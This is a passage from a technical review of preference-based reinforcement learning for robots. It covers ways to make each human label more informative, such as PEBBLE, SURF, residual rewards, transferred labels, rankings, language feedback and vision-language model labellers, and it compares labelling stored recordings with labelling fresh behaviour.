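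The system can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it. It then interprets the answer using only that feature. In symbols, the probability of choosing run $A$ over run $B$ is

$$\text{logistic}\left(\sum_l \beta_l w_l\left[\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)\right]\right)$$

where $\phi_l$ is a run's total for feature $l$ and $w_l$ its weight. The attention factor $\beta_l$ is zero for every feature that the person should ignore.

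In simulation, the informed prior improved the reward of the chosen runs by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary information gain that started from the unedited demonstrations. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four queries in one setting. Mistakes in the diagnosis reduced the benefit. If the system wrongly marked a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded what the demonstrations had shown and had to relearn it from the answers.

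Twelve people then tried an ordinary and an informed prior, each with and without explanations. They had to keep a coffee mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. For each of the four combinations, they saw three good runs and answered ten queries on each of two tasks. The poorly taught feature was the laptop in one task and the person in the other.

After ten queries, both the informed prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). These results probably overstate the benefit in practice, because the researchers gave the system the correct list of poorly taught features. The system chose questions by information gain in all four conditions, so the study doesn't show how well random questions would have worked.

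Explanations reduced workload and made queries easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. The informed prior alone had no effect on workload. People didn't feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, however, and their rankings of the four versions showed no clear preference. Some participants liked knowing what to look for, but one preferred to balance the features personally, and another was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

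The simulations support that second worry. When only one feature was poorly taught, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as more answers came in. Someone who judges only the distance to the laptop gives the robot no information about how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. The researchers suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing instructions partway would confuse people.

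## How can each label be made to teach more?

In 2017, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to backflip from about 900 human labels. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, taught it to flip with 50. Researchers have since cut label counts further by making more use of unlabelled experience, starting from a rough reward, or borrowing labels from other tasks. Some ask people for more than a choice between two clips, and others ask an AI model instead. These methods often reduce the number of labels by half or more, but few of the researchers timed the people who gave them.

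### Exploring before the first question

An untrained robot mostly twitches and falls, so a person comparing two clips of it has little to judge. Lee and colleagues therefore let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone sees a clip. During this time, it earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \ln \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest situation in the replay buffer. The reward is 0 at distance 1 from this neighbour and −2.3 at distance 0.1, so the agent gets more reward for trying new poses than for repeating old ones. This reward is unrelated to the task, but it gives the person more varied clips to compare.

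After exploring, the agent alternates between practice and batches of questions. Whenever the reward model changes, the system uses it to relabel every step in the replay buffer. Otherwise, if the buffer contained a high jump scored when the model still overrated jumps, the agent would keep learning from the old score. Because of relabelling, an answer that corrects the model also corrects the rewards of thousands of stored steps without taking more human time. This makes an off-policy algorithm practical even though the reward keeps changing.

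With 1,400 scripted labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks, averaged over ten runs. A version of the 2017 method with 2,100 labels didn't match its own counterpart trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance substantially and exploration improved it further. Robot arms needed many more labels, from 2,500 to 50,000 depending on the task. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need between two and 70 hours to provide them.

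The human tests were much smaller. The researchers themselves compared one-second clips, spending at most an hour. They used 50 answers to teach a cart to swing a pole, 50 for Hopper's backflip, 200 to make a four-legged robot wave a front leg, and another 200 to teach a two-legged walker to use both legs. The same walker had earned top scores while walking on one leg when trained on the programmed reward. The 50 answers for the backflip can be compared only roughly with the earlier 900, because the learning algorithms differed and nobody scored the two flips against each other.

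Unlabelled experience can also teach the reward model how the robot's body works. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues first train a network to predict how situations change over time, then build the reward model on top of it. Actions with similar consequences get similar representations, so one label should affect how more behaviours are scored. On three walking and running tasks, 50 labels gave the same performance as 500 with existing methods.

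### Labels from the reward model itself

A replay buffer contains far more pairs of clips than anyone can label. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model to label some of them, producing what researchers call pseudo-labels. The model predicts which clip in each pair a person would pick. If the predicted probability is above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks, the model trains on the prediction as if it were a human answer.

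A model can learn from pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions, partly because SURF also crops the clips. It cuts a slightly shorter piece from each clip in a pair, choosing the starting points at random, and assumes that the preference stays the same. Suppose the model gives one clip a total 4.6 points higher than the other, which means a 0.99 probability that the clip is preferred. In the cropped pair the difference might be only 3.7, for a probability of 0.976. Training on the pseudo-label then pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.024, instead of 0.01 for the full clips. Both pushes are tiny compared with the push from a surprising human label, but SURF can make a great many of them. It also crops the pairs that people have labelled.

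On a task where a robot arm opens a window, Park and colleagues' method, SURF, needed 400 labels from a scripted labeller to match training on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. On the walker's walking task, SURF beat PEBBLE with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, with the largest gains at 50 and 100. Pseudo-labels and crops each helped on their own, but worked best together.

But the model may be confidently wrong. If it still overrates high jumps, it might assign a probability of 0.995 to a jump that ends in a crash being preferred to a low hop. That is above the threshold, so SURF would train on this pseudo-label and strengthen the mistake. SURF recalculates its pseudo-labels during training, so a few contrary human answers could lower the model's confidence enough to stop this. Until then, the threshold won't exclude the mistake, because it filters pseudo-labels by the model's confidence,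 not their accuracy.

Park and colleagues found that performance fell when they lowered the threshold to 0.95, and fell slightly when they used seven pseudo-labelled pairs for every labelled one instead of four. In a later nine-task comparison by Hu and colleagues, SURF did worse than PEBBLE on six tasks, including all three with a robot arm. The reward model's errors are one possible reason, but the settings may also have suited these tasks less well than the original ones.

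Cropping can remove the behaviour that a label was based on. If a person preferred a clip for its clean landing, the label no longer fits once the landing is cropped out. This probably matters little for repetitive running and more for a short clip with one decisive moment.

### Starting from a rough reward

The first labels usually teach a reward model things a programmer could have specified in advance, such as that a gripper should approach the object. One remedy is to train the model on demonstrations first and then adjust it with preferences, but Cao and colleagues found that this can fail badly. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, training with an adjusted model got stuck at a 20% success rate. They blame the sudden change in what the network trains on, which can damage what it learned before.

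Their residual reward model keeps the original reward fixed and learns a correction to it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0(s,a))$$

Here $r_0$ is the rough reward and $r'$ is the correction, which the system learns from preference labels. Starting from the same demonstrations, this version reached 100% success on the button task. The correction network also receives the rough reward as an input, so it can learn to reverse that reward. When Cao and colleagues deliberately gave the rough reward the wrong sign, the arm still learned to succeed every time.

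They tried rough rewards from three sources: a handwritten formula based on distances, a function written by GPT-5, and a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations. They then cut the number of scripted labels from the usual 5,000. With 500 labels in small batches, or 1,250 in less frequent batches, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with a handwritten or GPT-5 reward stayed at 85% or more. The version with the inferred reward did poorly with small batches because the demonstrations covered too few situations.

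A rough reward also limits the damage from wrong labels. When 10% of the labels for the button task were wrong, the version with a handwritten reward succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 16% for the method it built on. With 15% wrong, the success rates were 46% and 2%. When a physical arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, policies trained in simulation with a handwritten reward succeeded in 95% of trials after 800,000 training steps, while PEBBLE's never succeeded. Training with the handwritten reward still used 50 scripted labels every 5,000 steps, or about 8,000 by that point.

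Part of this saving comes from shifting work from the labeller to someone else. A person has to write the formula or give the demonstrations, and the distance formula requires the object's position, which a camera image doesn't directly show. GPT-5 removes some of that work, and its rewards were the best of the three for most of the arm tasks. However, the four-legged robot learned more slowly with them than with the handwritten rule to keep its body upright.

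### Borrowing labels from other tasks

Someone who has labelled clips of a robot arm opening a door shouldn't have to teach it again, on a new task, to move directly and not shake. Early attempts to reuse such labels still needed many of them. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Hejna and Sadigh that used about ten thousand labels on ten earlier tasks, then hundreds or thousands more on the new one. When Wang and colleagues gave this method 100 labels on each of a few earlier tasks and 100 human labels on the new one, it performed poorly.

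PrefO2O uses 100 human labels per earlier task, usually on three tasks, and none on the new one. At three to five seconds each, 300 labels would take 15 to 25 minutes. The annotators were graduate students and staff with some experience of robot-arm tasks, and they labelled stored recordings. A network learns to represent the difference between the two clips in each pair in a way that hides which task the pair came from. The same labels also train a reward model.

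The agent then starts practising the new task with this reward model. The system draws pairs of the agent's clips, matches each with similar labelled pairs from the earlier tasks, and takes a weighted vote. If 70% of the weight goes to pairs in which the annotator picked the first clip, the system labels the first clip as better, with a confidence of 0.7. It then multiplies this confidence by a factor that measures how well the new pair fits the patterns in the old ones. The factor is 0.37 for a pair that fits as well as the average labelled pair and 0.14 for one with twice the error, so the labels have weights of 0.26 and 0.09 in training.

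On simulated arm and walking tasks, with five runs each, PrefO2O matched or beat agents trained on the new task with scripted labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the wins to its head start. PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the earlier tasks used a different robot. After training in simulation, it stacked cubes with a physical arm in seven of ten trials and moved an object into a container in six of ten. An older transfer method succeeded in two stacking trials and one container trial.

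This is an impressive result for no labels, but it probably depends on how similar the tasks are. The features that best explained the learned preferences were progress towards the object, a direct path and, to a lesser extent, smooth movement. These are desirable in almost any arm task, but they don't show what the person wants done with the object. The borrowed votes would presumably be much the same whether someone wanted a drawer open or shut. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with entirely new kinds of preference remain unsolved. For those, a few labels on the new task seem well worth the time.

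### Asking for more than a choice

People can also give more information in each answer. Someone who ranks four clips picks one of 24 possible orders, which can carry up to 4.6 bits instead of one. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings by treating them as a series of choices: the best of all the clips, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If three clips have totals of 2, 1 and 0, the probability that a person ranks them in that order is

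$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.49$$

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that learning from whole rankings takes less data than splitting them into pairs. But a person may need five mental comparisons to sort four clips, so ranking them may take nearly as much judging as labelling five separate pairs. It does save viewing time, because the person watches four clips instead of ten. Ranking should therefore help most with long clips and hardly at all with one-second clips. The ranking times in *Beyond Labels* suggest keeping the sets small.

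Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, had people compare groups of runs instead of single runs. Their robot searches a simulated house for an object, and its policy accepts weights for five goals, such as speed, safety and exploration, so the system only has to learn a user's weights. All the runs in a group use the same weights, so the difference between a cautious group and a hurried one may be more obvious than the difference between one run of each kind.

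The table shows how often human judges thought the resulting behaviour was the better match for the intended scenario. The last column is calculated from the group sizes.

| Form of comparison | Answers | Judges' preference rate | Runs to watch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One run against one | 50 | 55.2% | 100 |
| Two runs against two | 25 | 65.0% | 100 |
| Five runs against five | 10 | 58.8% | 100 |

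People gave half as many answers with groups of two, or a fifth as many with groups of five, but still had to watch the same number of runs. Hwang and colleagues call this a reduction in labelling effort but do not report any times. Groups of two produced better behaviour from the same footage, but the system also used a different calculation to learn from groups, which may explain some of the improvement. One written instruction, which ChatGPT turned into weights, scored 60.0%, higher than 50 ordinary comparisons, at least when the five goals were already known.

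A person can also say what should change. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) showed people one run at a time and let them type a comment such as "move farther from the stove". The system represents each run as a point and each comment as a direction in the same space. It adds the comment to the run to get an imaginary improved run, then trains the reward model to prefer it to the original. It also assumes the person chose the most important improvement, so it ranks this imaginary run above those that other comments would have produced, which gives several comparisons from one comment.

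Ten people answered 20 queries with each method for a physical arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. Comments, including typing, took 11.3% less time per query than choices, and the learned behaviour got better ratings (p < 0.05 over the whole session). Average scores in the final survey were 23.9% higher for comments. This is one of the few cases where a richer answer reduced the measured time as well as the number of queries, presumably because people watched one run instead of two.

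Nine of the ten users found comments time-efficient, compared with one for choices, but eight found choices convenient, compared with six for comments. Answer times also varied more for comments, since some runs required more thought about what to write. Yang and colleagues also had to collect 321 runs and nearly 500 sentences beforehand to teach the system what comments mean, and it can only follow comments about objects in that data. For one user answering 20 questions, this preparation would take far more time than the comments save. The method makes more sense for a robot with many users, or for an interface that people will use for months.

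### Asking an AI model

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can answer the queries in place of people. A system typically gives the model a description of the task and images of two outcomes, and asks it to choose between them. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the model can also answer "no preference". *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses one image per outcome because models still judge videos and image sequences less reliably in complex scenes. A single image can show whether a drawer is open, but not whether Hopper is moving up or down.

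AI models also suit long rankings better than people do. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* uses an AI model to rank several outcomes in a single query, on the grounds that it doesn't get tired. The model can also label the agent's latest behaviour at any hour.

In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), roughly 20 to 30% of the vision-language model's labels were wrong according to the benchmark's true reward. Newer models may do better. This figure doesn't measure how often the model would agree with a person, since people's answers also differ from the programmed reward. Still, error rates like this can ruin training. In the button experiment by Cao and colleagues, an ordinary preference method almost never succeeded when 15% of its labels were wrong.

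Leaving out the AI model's ties improved the results. Liu and colleagues found ties valuable, but theirs came from a program with access to the rewards, so a tie meant that the two clips had nearly equal rewards. A vision-language model may call two images equal because it can't detect the difference.

Another remedy is to change the loss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* points to the mean absolute error, the gap between the label and the predicted probability. Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a probability of 0.953 and the AI labeller picks the second. The usual cross-entropy loss pushes the scores with a strength of 0.953, while the absolute error pushes them with a strength of $P(1-P)$, or only 0.045. The weaker push limits the harm if the label is mistaken, but it also limits what the model learns if the label is correct. Because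 surprising answers are the main benefit of labelling fresh behaviour, the absolute error is a sensible choice only if most surprises are the labeller's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues found that PrefO2O's borrowed labels were more accurate than the labels that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave to images of the new task. They say that GPT-4o judged whether the movements looked plausible and missed distinctions that mattered for the task. They also report that GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when the earlier tasks used a different robot. This is odd, because GPT-4o did not use the earlier tasks, so the comparison deserves some caution.

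Cost may also be a problem. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) note that each query to a large model costs money, and that these models are slow because they generate their answers piece by piece. The 2017 contractors cost less than a cent per label, so a model has to be very cheap to beat them on price alone. It can much more easily cost less than a specialist or someone who has to wait beside a slow robot.

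### Saving people for the hard pairs

Ghosh and colleagues combine a small, cheap image-text model with a better labeller, which can be a person or a large vision-language model. Their system, ROVED, uses the small model to score how closely each image in a clip matches a description such as "open the door". It adds up these scores and labels the clip with the higher total as better. It then measures how much this label conflicts with the reward model's prediction as $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the label.

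The thresholds change during training, but suppose they are 1 and 3. If $P$ is 0.6, the conflict is 0.5 and the system keeps the label. If $P$ is 0.1, the conflict is 2.3 and the system can send the pair to the better labeller. If $P$ is 0.02, the conflict is 3.9, so the system treats the cheap model's label as wrong and reverses it. The better labeller's answers train both the reward model and the cheap model.

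On simulated robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50 to 80% fewer labels from the better labeller. Reusing the adjusted image-text model on related tasks raised the total saving to between 75 and 90%. These figures measure the number of labels, not the time spent labelling. People judge only the pairs that two models couldn't settle, which may well take longer than average.

Like SURF, ROVED is vulnerable to a reward model that is confidently wrong, which in ROVED can overrule a correct label from the model used in place of a person. If both models make the same mistake about a pair, that pair isn't sent to a person. Also sending a few random pairs to a person would reveal some of these shared errors, while giving up only a small part of the saving in human labels.

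Some preferences are also missing from the task description. The walker that hopped on one leg received top scores for walking, and an AI labeller given the instruction "walk forward" might have approved. Lee and colleagues saw that the gait looked wrong and needed 200 preference labels to correct it.

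## Can stored behaviour be labelled instead?

Stored behaviour can be labelled instead if the recordings contain the desired behaviour, or at least the pieces of it. The agent can then learn from labels on old clips, without any new trials. Researchers report using few labels for this, sometimes only ten per task. But agents can do well on several popular benchmarks with no labels at all, so good results there with few labels are little evidence that the labels helped. The few direct comparisons suggest that an agent usually learns more from a label on recent behaviour than from one on stored behaviour.

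### From recordings to a policy

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, set out the basic procedure. It starts with a fixed collection of runs, which may come from a random policy, several policies or robots doing other tasks. The system cuts these runs into clips and asks a person to compare pairs. A reward model learns from the answers and then scores every step in the collection, including those nobody watched. An offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns only from stored experience, then trains a policy on the scored steps. In a small maze, the method used 15 scripted labels to score a million recorded steps and nearly matched training with the true reward.

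The robot doesn't move during any of this, so it can't hurt anyone. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the procedure to train a robot to move through crowds. In its simulator recordings, 23.6% of the runs ended in a collision, which would be too dangerous among real pedestrians. The labels came from rules instead of people. A clip without a collision ranked above one with a collision, and otherwise the clip with more progress towards the goal ranked higher. This takes no labelling time, but someone has to write the rules, which brings back some of the work of designing a reward.

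Several people can label stored data at once, and the labels can be reused. Another team can train a different policy on them, and Wang and colleagues used stored labels from old tasks to start a robot on new ones.

Some of this convenience disappears if the system uses earlier answers to choose later questions. Shin and colleagues' system retrains its reward models after every one to ten answers, depending on the task, and uses them to pick the next pairs. The person therefore has to wait for the computer, though not for the robot, and ten people can't simply split the questions between them.

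### The shortcut nobody recorded

Suppose a delivery robot has always travelled from a stockroom to a hospital ward along a corridor, which takes 20 steps. A shortcut through a laboratory would take 5 steps, but no recording shows the robot in the laboratory. The reward model learns a score of −1 per step from clips of the corridor.

The labels don't determine the score for the laboratory. If the network happens to apply the −1 inside the laboratory too, the shortcut loses 5 points and scores much better than the corridor. If the laboratory is full of glassware, the correct penalty might be 50 points. A reward model with either score would predict people's answers about the corridor equally well, so another thousand corridor labels wouldn't help.

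With fresh labels, the robot would try the door and might break some glass, but someone would then see a clip of it among the glassware and the score would fall. With stored data, nobody finds the mistake until the policy is finished.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed the same pattern in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In their experiments, policies trained on mistaken rewards collected high predicted rewards but low true rewards.

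A reward model can learn the wrong thing even from behaviour that the recordings show. If all the careful deliveries happened in daylight, it may learn to reward daylight. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) addresses this kind of error partly by sorting selected uncertain runs into a precise order. Sorting uses 150 of the 300 answers on the simpler tasks and 200 of the 600 on the harder ones.

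### How much coverage is enough?

Theorists measure coverage by comparing how often the best policy would do something with how often the recordings show it. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use the ratio

$$C = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the best policy $\pi^*$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The denominator is the same probability for $\mu$, the policy that made the recordings. If the best policy always uses the side door at step 3 and one recorded run in 50 does so, the ratio is at least 50. If no recorded run does, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. The recordings need to cover only what the best policy would do, not everything the robot could do.

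With $n$ labelled pairs of runs, each $H$ steps long, the guaranteed limit on the loss compared with the best policy is roughly proportional to

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

This leaves out logarithms, errors from imperfect networks and constants that describe how people's choices depend on the difference between two runs. The number of labels needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to $C$. If the door determines $C$, recordings in which one run in 50 uses it need 25 times as many labels as recordings in which every second run does.

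Earlier theoretical results were less favourable. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to depend on the whole run, and their coverage condition applies to whole runs, which can make it far harder to meet than a step-by-step condition. Suppose a route has ten junctions, and the recorded robot takes the correct turn at each one half the time but reaches the next junction either way. The step-by-step ratio is 2, but only one run in 1,024 takes every turn correctly, so the ratio for whole runs is 1,024.

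Zhan and colleagues also proved lower bounds showing that such a condition is necessary. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from these bounds that learning from stored preferences is strictly harder than learning from stored rewards. Ren and Xie's result needs only the step-by-step ratio, but it assumes that rewards add up over steps and that all the recordings came from a single policy that acts only on the current situation. Many real collections mix several policies, so it isn't obvious which result describes them better.

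The assumption that rewards add up matters a lot. Ren and Xie also consider tasks where a run succeeds only if every step does, and the learner sees only the final outcome. In the worst case, the number of runs needed doubles with each extra step, even if $C$ is at most 2. With 20 steps, getting within 12.5 percentage points of the best success rate could take more than 260,000 runs. For language models, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also proves that coverage limits what any method can learn from stored comparisons alone.

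### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Since the labels can't settle what the laboratory is like, a cautious system assumes the worst. The method that Zhan and colleagues propose keeps the whole set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that explain the answers nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\left[J(\pi;r) - J_{\text{ref}}(r)\right]$$

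where $J(\pi;r)$ is the policy's average total under reward $r$ and $J_{\text{ref}}(r)$ is the average total of a reference set of runs, such as the recorded ones. The subtraction is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between runs.

In the delivery example, the recorded runs total −20 under both versions of the reward, so staying in the corridor scores 0 under both. The shortcut scores +15 if the laboratory is harmless and −30 if it is full of glassware. Because the shortcut's worst case is −30, the robot stays in the corridor. If the laboratory is empty, the robot misses out on 15 points on every trip.

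The exact calculation usually requires too much computation, so practical methods approximate it. Some subtract a penalty where several reward models disagree. Many offline algorithms also discourage actions that are rare in the recordings, whatever the reward model predicts.

### Benchmarks that hardly need a reward

This built-in caution has a strange side effect. Before testing their method, Shin and colleagues replaced the true reward in a popular collection of benchmark recordings with zero, or with the same constant at every step, neither of which contains any information about the task. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs.

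| Recordings | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, medium-quality policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, expert policy | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| Cheetah, medium-quality policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Larger maze, random destinations | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Traffic merging, random policy | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

For Hopper and the cheetah, a constant reward worked about as well as the true one. One reason is that the algorithm imitates the recordings when all rewards are zero, which works well if the recordings show good behaviour.

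Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found a second reason in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on zero rewards, random rewards and the true rewards with the sign reversed, and the agents often performed much better than the policy that made the recordings. In a small example, an agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded runs that touched the lava stopped early, while runs that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The algorithm assumed the worst about anything beyond the end of a recording, so it favoured long runs, and the longest ones led to the key. It learned to reach the key with all three wrong rewards, while an agent that only imitated the recordings failed.

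This undermines some claims of label efficiency. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, the best reward that Shin and colleagues learned from labels scored 94 on the medium-quality Hopper recordings, but a constant reward works out at about 104. In the larger maze, the best learned reward scored 86 and the constant reward scored less than a random policy, so the labels clearly helped there.

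A fairer measure of the labels is how much of the gap they close between the score with the best uninformative reward and the score with the true reward. Shin and colleagues kept only the five of 17 tasks where this gap was large enough. One of those five is still doubtful, because an agent trained on recordings of a simulated cheetah moving at random scored just 11 with the true reward. Li and colleagues recommend testing every offline method with wrong rewards as well as the true one.

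They also point out that more varied recordings make a better policy possible but can make the agent more sensitive to errors in the reward. The best collection for learning from labels may therefore be risky if the labels are poor. Someone with narrow recordings of good behaviour might do better to try training without labels first.

### Behaviour that no recording shows in full

Shin and colleagues designed new tasks to test cases where labels do matter. In one, the recordings showed an agent moving between random points in an open maze. One of the researchers labelled clips to teach the agent to circle the maze anticlockwise. No recording contained a complete circuit, but the agent learned to make one by joining pieces of different runs. It would presumably have failed if every run had missed the same corner.

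In another task, the recordings were 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole attached. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 of the 200 steps in the recordings, and for 111 steps after training. When the goal was to spin the pole anticlockwise, the average number of steps that met the goal rose from 72 to 190.

Six people also tried the system, each answering 100 randomly chosen queries per task. The system then selected from these answers. In the larger maze, the best version scored 123, compared with 135 for the true reward. All six people taught the circling behaviour successfully.

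### Ten labels per task

*OPRIDE*, introduced earlier as a way to ask about the best policy, uses only ten labels per task, apparently from a program. It trains several reward models and, for each one, a value function $V$ that estimates future reward. It then looks for the pair of runs and the two value functions with the largest

$$\left|\left[V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\right]-\left[V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\right]\right|$$

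Suppose one function values the two runs at 10 and 4, and another values them at 6 and 9. The score is $|4-(-5)|=9$, because the functions rank the runs in opposite orders. If the second function gave 6 and 0 instead, the score would be zero. The functions would still value each run differently, but both would put the first run 6 ahead of the second, so comparing the runs couldn't distinguish the functions.

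The method adds caution by discounting later rewards more heavily wherever the value estimates disagree most. If the usual discount factor is 0.99 and the cautious one is 0.8, a reward ten uncertain steps away counts for 11% of its value instead of 90%.

On ten robot-arm tasks, the average score was 65, compared with 57 for the best rival and 30 for the method of Shin and colleagues, all with ten labels. The researchers also tested wrong rewards on seven tasks. The middle column below gives the best score from a zero, random or reversed reward.

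| Arm task | Best wrong reward | Ten labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pushing a coffee mug | 7.6 | 59.4 |
| Sweeping | 29.0 | 78.5 |
| Pushing around a wall | 81.9 | 102.2 |
| Disassembling | 16.8 | 26.6 |
| Hammering | 46.1 | 50.3 |
| Pushing | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Football | 44.0 | 45.4 |

The labels helped a great deal on the first two tasks and hardly at all on the last two. Using ten labels can even lower the score. On the pushing task, the method of Shin and colleagues scored 10.6 with ten labels, while an agent given a zero reward scored 57.5.

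The choice of questions seems to explain much of the success. When questions were chosen at random, with the same cautious discount, the sweeping score fell from 78.5 to 28.7. But the system must update its reward models and value functions after every answer, so a person would spend most of a ten-question session waiting.

### Learning from the recordings first

Unlabelled recordings can do some of the teaching before anyone answers a question. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), networks first learn which situations tend to follow each action, for policies with many different goals. Each goal corresponds to a list of numbers $z$, and choosing $z$ also chooses a policy. The labels then only have to identify the right $z$, through

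$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(z\cdot b_1 - z\cdot b_2\right)$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ summarise the situations in the two clips. This means finding a few hundred numbers at most, which is much easier than training a whole reward network. The system then uses the same labels to adjust the networks themselves, which raised the average score on the walker tasks from 533 to 763.

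Yang and colleagues avoided benchmarks on which agents can do well even with wrong rewards. They used 2,000 scripted labels per task on 16 simulated tasks, with recordings from agents that had explored without a goal. The best earlier method averaged 254 on the walker tasks. On the four-legged tasks, it averaged 631 and the new method averaged 847. Cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the average on the four-legged tasks by only about 10%. A person would need 10 to 17 minutes to give 200 labels, compared with up to nearly three hours for 2,000.

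The coverage of the recordings still limited the method's performance. When the task was to move a point to one of four corners, the method scored 927 for the top left but only 6 for the bottom right. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the recordings, in which the point rarely visited that corner.

The advantage was also smaller with human labels. On a button-pressing task, the new method succeeded 71% of the time and the best alternative 70%. On two tasks with a simulated hand and a pen, the new method did better than the best alternative on one (89 against 75) and worse on the other (70 against 76).

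### Asking about simulated runs

The recordings can also be used to build a simulator. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a model on them to predict what each action leads to. Their method, Sim-OPRL, finds a good policy for each of several plausible rewards, runs these policies in the model and asks a person to compare the two simulated runs for which the answer is most uncertain. Sim-OPRL avoids situations where the model's predictions are unreliable. As with fresh labels, the person judges behaviour that might turn out to be the best, but no robot has to perform it.

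In theory, this removes the penalty for recordings that poorly cover the reward, though the model still has to predict the best policy's behaviour well. Better recordings can also reduce the number of labels needed. If the target is a loss of at most $\epsilon$ and the model's errors alone cause a loss of $\epsilon_T$, the number of labels grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. With a target of 20 points, a model whose errors cause a loss of 12 needs about 3.5 times as many labels as one whose errors cause a loss of 5.

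*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses a learned model to produce new clips, but it labels them with its reward model and keeps only the high-confidence labels. This saves more human time, but as with other machine-made labels, some high-confidence labels may be wrong.

### Stored labels against fresh ones

Pace and colleagues also compared stored and fresh labels directly, which few studies have done. They counted how many labels each approach needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The labels seem to have come from a program, and each figure is an average of six experiments.

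| Task | Stored clips | Simulated runs | New runs in the real environment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small toy problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid navigation | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room navigation | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running cheetah | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The system chose the stored clips by uncertainty, but still needed about twice as many labels as with new runs on the navigation and cheetah tasks, and nearly nine times as many on the sepsis task. With new runs, though, the agent also learned how the environment works, which it had to learn entirely from recordings when using stored clips or simulated runs. On the cheetah task, switching from stored clips to simulated runs saved 21 labels, probably because the questions were about more relevant behaviour. Switching from simulated runs to new ones saved another 14, but this may be mostly because the agent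 learned more about the environment.

Other evidence is even less direct. The 2017 experiment with labels only at the start of training used equal label counts, but its stored clips came from an untrained agent. The theory behind *OPRIDE* suggests that an agent learns more from each label when it has a large collection of recordings than when it has to learn everything online. That supports having recordings, but it doesn't show that old clips are better to label. The missing experiment would have real people label equal numbers of stored and fresh clips for agents with equal experience of the environment.

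Labelling stored behaviour can still be more practical, even if each label is less informative. For the cheetah, a person would take four to six minutes to give 71 answers and two or three to give 36, but waiting for a slow physical robot would easily cancel out that difference. For sepsis, if a doctor needed a minute per comparison, labelling would take almost 11 hours with stored clips, just under four with simulated runs and 75 minutes with new runs. But new runs would mean trying unproven treatments on patients, so the doctor would have to choose between stored clips and simulated runs.

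Where new trials are safe, it would make sense to label the recordings first and then show people a few clips of the finished policy. They would notice immediately if, for example, the delivery robot had started cutting through the laboratory.

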